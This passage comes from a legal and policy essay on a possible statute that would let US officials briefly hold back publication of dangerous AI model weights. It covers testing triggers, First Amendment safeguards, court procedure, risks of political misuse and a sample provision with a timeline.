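Congress usually passes a large defence bill in December, and members try to attach other measures to it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that this year's AI proposals mostly concern chips. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. None of the provisions the roundup describes would let an official hold back a model release.

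Bills that have not passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They have promised to investigate AI companies and chip exports, but their plans for legislation are less settled. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require audits when AI systems help build their successors. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, which Moran co-chairs.

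The clearest call for a power like the one in Case A comes from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders. Lau and colleagues report that the group wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A bill granting this power would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, so it would need Republican support.

### Amodei's blocking power and Vagle's safeguards

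Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for such a power two days before Commerce sent his company its letter. In his 10 June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the four risks he wanted tested: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" if the testing found unacceptable risks.

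Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein presumes the June letter was not what Amodei had in mind. He argues that Congress should set standards and define a process.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if the government delayed its open-weight competitors. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that Amodei rejects a ban on open models but says his preferred remedies favour companies that already own the computing power. This conflict of interest is a good reason to keep companies out of decisions about rivals' models, but it doesn't show that testing is a bad idea.

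Vagle would build First Amendment protections into any such system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. I think this is right, because unneeded protections would only give the government some extra work, whereas if Congress leaves them out and weights turn out to be speech, courts may strike down the whole system, perhaps in the middle of an emergency. The protections would have to include the *Freedman* safeguards: a short restraint, a quick decision by a judge, and a burden of proof on the government.

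### What should trigger a hold

Congress could define a dangerous model by how much computation went into training it or by what it can do in a test.

A developer knows its training computation in advance, and officials can't easily manipulate the figure. The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars, covering systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at market prices. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, a little under the Diffusion Rule's threshold. But that number would rise every year as computing got cheaper. Computation is also a crude measure of danger, because most models above any threshold would be harmless, and a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than any of them.

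A capability test measures what the government is worried about, which matters greatly if a judge applies strict or intermediate scrutiny. Moran has used this approach in another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, calls a capability threshold tricky but great in theory. However, a developer may not know whether its model exceeds the threshold until somebody tests it.

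Congress could use training computation to determine which developers must notify the government before they publish model weights, and a test result to determine whether the government may stop publication.

### Who decides, and for how long

Mark and Scher point to three systems that Congress could copy: the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs, the Food and Drug Administration's staged approval of medicines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's accident-prevention requirements. In all three, a company must satisfy the regulator before going ahead. That is sensible for a reactor, but the same rule for model weights would make every release illegal until an official approved it. An emergency hold restricts far less speech because publication stays legal unless the government acts.

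Using outside assessors, as Amodei proposes, would make it harder for officials to invent a danger. But the assessors may lack clearances for the most sensitive tests, and those paid by the developer have a reason to please it. Congress could let government scientists or an approved outside laboratory do the testing, and bar the responsible official from signing a hold without a written finding from whoever did the tests.

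The hold should take effect as soon as the developer receives it, because the developer could otherwise upload the files before a judge rules. The best support for a short hold without a prior court order is *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), in which customs officers had seized allegedly obscene pictures. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure law by reading it to require the government to go to court within 14 days and the trial court to decide within 60 more, though a hold on weights could be much shorter.

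Under the Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is treated as denied. The company can then ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and no end date for the order. These terms might be acceptable for switching off a malfunctioning system, but applied to publication they would repeat the main faults of the film censorship law in *Freedman*.

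### Proof, secrets and money

The government should have to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the ordinary civil test and proof beyond reasonable doubt. With a lower standard, the government would win more cases at first, but an appeals court would be more likely to strike down the law. The statute should also require a comparison between the model in question and models people can already download.

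Some of the evidence will be secret. A statute could let the judge see all of it, entitle the company to an unclassified summary, and provide security clearances in advance to a few lawyers whom developers could hire. Without those clearances, the judge would hear only the government's account of the most important tests.

Congress could require the government to pay a company's documented costs, up to a fixed daily limit, whenever a court ended a hold because the government had not proved its case. Compensation would make officials more careful and would weaken a claim that the government had taken the company's property. Basing it on documented costs would avoid arguments about the value of a free release.

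The Kill Switch Act would fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed an order. But a company can upload weights in an afternoon, and the damage is then permanent, so the total fine might be only $20 million. A large single fine and criminal liability for executives would deter publication better.

### Hosts and foreign developers

An order should bind every American host and cloud company that has notice of it. Congress should protect those that obey in good faith from lawsuits by the developer, as the Defense Production Act does for companies that obey its orders. Congress should also specify that section 230 does not prevent enforcement.

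A foreign developer could ignore a duty to notify. In Case B, officials would therefore have to test the model through whatever access the company offered before release, or test the files once they reached an American server. They could then order the host to keep the page closed. The government should still go to court, because Americans who want to read or use foreign material have First Amendment rights even if the developer has none. In Case C, the same order could remove the page, but Congress would have to say that the power covers files already public.

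### The case against any such power

A power to delay publication may change what researchers do even if officials rarely use it. A university laboratory might drop a project on pathogens, or release only a hosted version of its model, to avoid a dispute with the government. Requiring notice only for very large models would spare most university laboratories, although specialised biological models would still need a lower threshold.

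Political misuse worries me more. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's task force on superintelligence, said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato warns that this or a later administration could use its broad powers against a company it considered too "woke". It mostly objects to powers without thresholds or published reasons, so a narrow statute could improve on the present position. But a President who wanted to punish a developer could still press scientists for a convenient test result, and officials could threaten a hold without signing one. Cato favours making officials disclose their communications with companies, and says Senators Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden introduced the JAWBONE Act to deal with informal pressure.

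Critics also say restrictions would help China. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that Chinese laboratories are already the world's default source of open weights, partly because American releases are too irregular for customers to plan around. It proposes giving American laboratories antitrust protection for cooperating on security if they publish capable models on a schedule. A 2026 open letter from Microsoft and other companies says American leadership depends on open models reaching every part of the economy. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* considers restriction a greater danger to innovation and liberty than open models are to security. Another essay in Just Security objects that export controls delay competitors without producing breakthroughs at home.

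These are strong arguments against licensing every open model, but weaker ones against a rare hold on a model that has failed a test. The Manhattan Institute itself favors publishing models only after an independent risk evaluation. If a Chinese model with the same abilities were already available, the government could not hold the American one under the comparison test. The power to hold models would still do some harm, because investors and customers dislike products that an official can delay at the last minute.

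### A model provision

In plain words, Congress could write something like this:

1. **Notice.** A developer must notify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation 30 days before publishing the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological. It must let the centre test the model without safeguards.
2. **Hold.** The head of BIS may forbid the publication of any model's weights for 72 hours. The official must first have a written finding from the testers that the model gives substantial help with a biological weapon or a destructive cyberattack, and much more help than any model the public can already download. The opinions a model expresses are never a reason for a hold.
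3. **Court.** The hold ends after 72 hours unless the Justice Department has sued. If it has, the hold ends 14 days after service unless a judge extends it. If the judge refuses, the hold continues for two days so that the government can appeal.
4. **Proof.** The government must prove the finding by clear and convincing evidence, and must show that an order would reduce the danger. The judge may extend the hold for 90 days, and once more on new evidence.
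5. **Evidence.** The company receives an unclassified summary within a day of the order, and its cleared lawyers may read the rest.
6. **Reach.** The order binds the developer, anyone with an advance copy, and any American host that has notice of it. It applies whatever the export rules say about published material and whatever IEEPA says about informational materials.
7. **Limits.** The company may still publish papers and offer the model through its own servers. The government pays for a hold that it cannot justify, reports every hold and every informal request to Congress, and loses the power after four years unless Congress renews it.

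### Case A under the provision

Suppose the developer gave notice a month ago, and the testers finish at noon on Tuesday. They have already tested the best open models for comparison.

| Time | Hours since the result | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, noon | 0 | The testers report the danger, and an official phones the company and asks it to wait |
| Tuesday, 6 p.m. | 6 | The company has refused, and the testers sign their finding |
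| Tuesday, 9 p.m. | 9 | The head of BIS signs the hold and sends it to the company, its cloud partners and the main hosting sites |
| Wednesday, noon | 24 | The company has the summary, and its cleared lawyers start on the secret evidence |
| Thursday, 3 p.m. | 51 | The Justice Department sues and files its sworn statements |
| Friday, noon | 72 | The company launches its hosted version and its technical paper, without the weights |
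| Friday, 9 p.m. | 81 | The hold would have ended if the government had not sued |
| The following Wednesday | About 190 | The judge hears both sides |
| The Tuesday after that, 9 p.m. | 345 | The hold ends unless the judge has extended it |

BIS could probably send an export letter almost as quickly today. The new statute would help after the order was issued, because the developer could no longer argue that Congress never authorised it, that published weights are exempt, or that the developer had no hearing. The developer could still argue that the order violates the First Amendment. Congress cannot remove that objection, but several justices in the Pentagon Papers case might have voted differently if a statute like this had existed.

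If the judge extended the hold, software companies would have up to six months to fix the flaws a hacking model could exploit, or laboratories would have that long to improve their checks on orders for synthetic DNA. If the judge refused and the appeal failed, the hold would delay publication by about two weeks at most.
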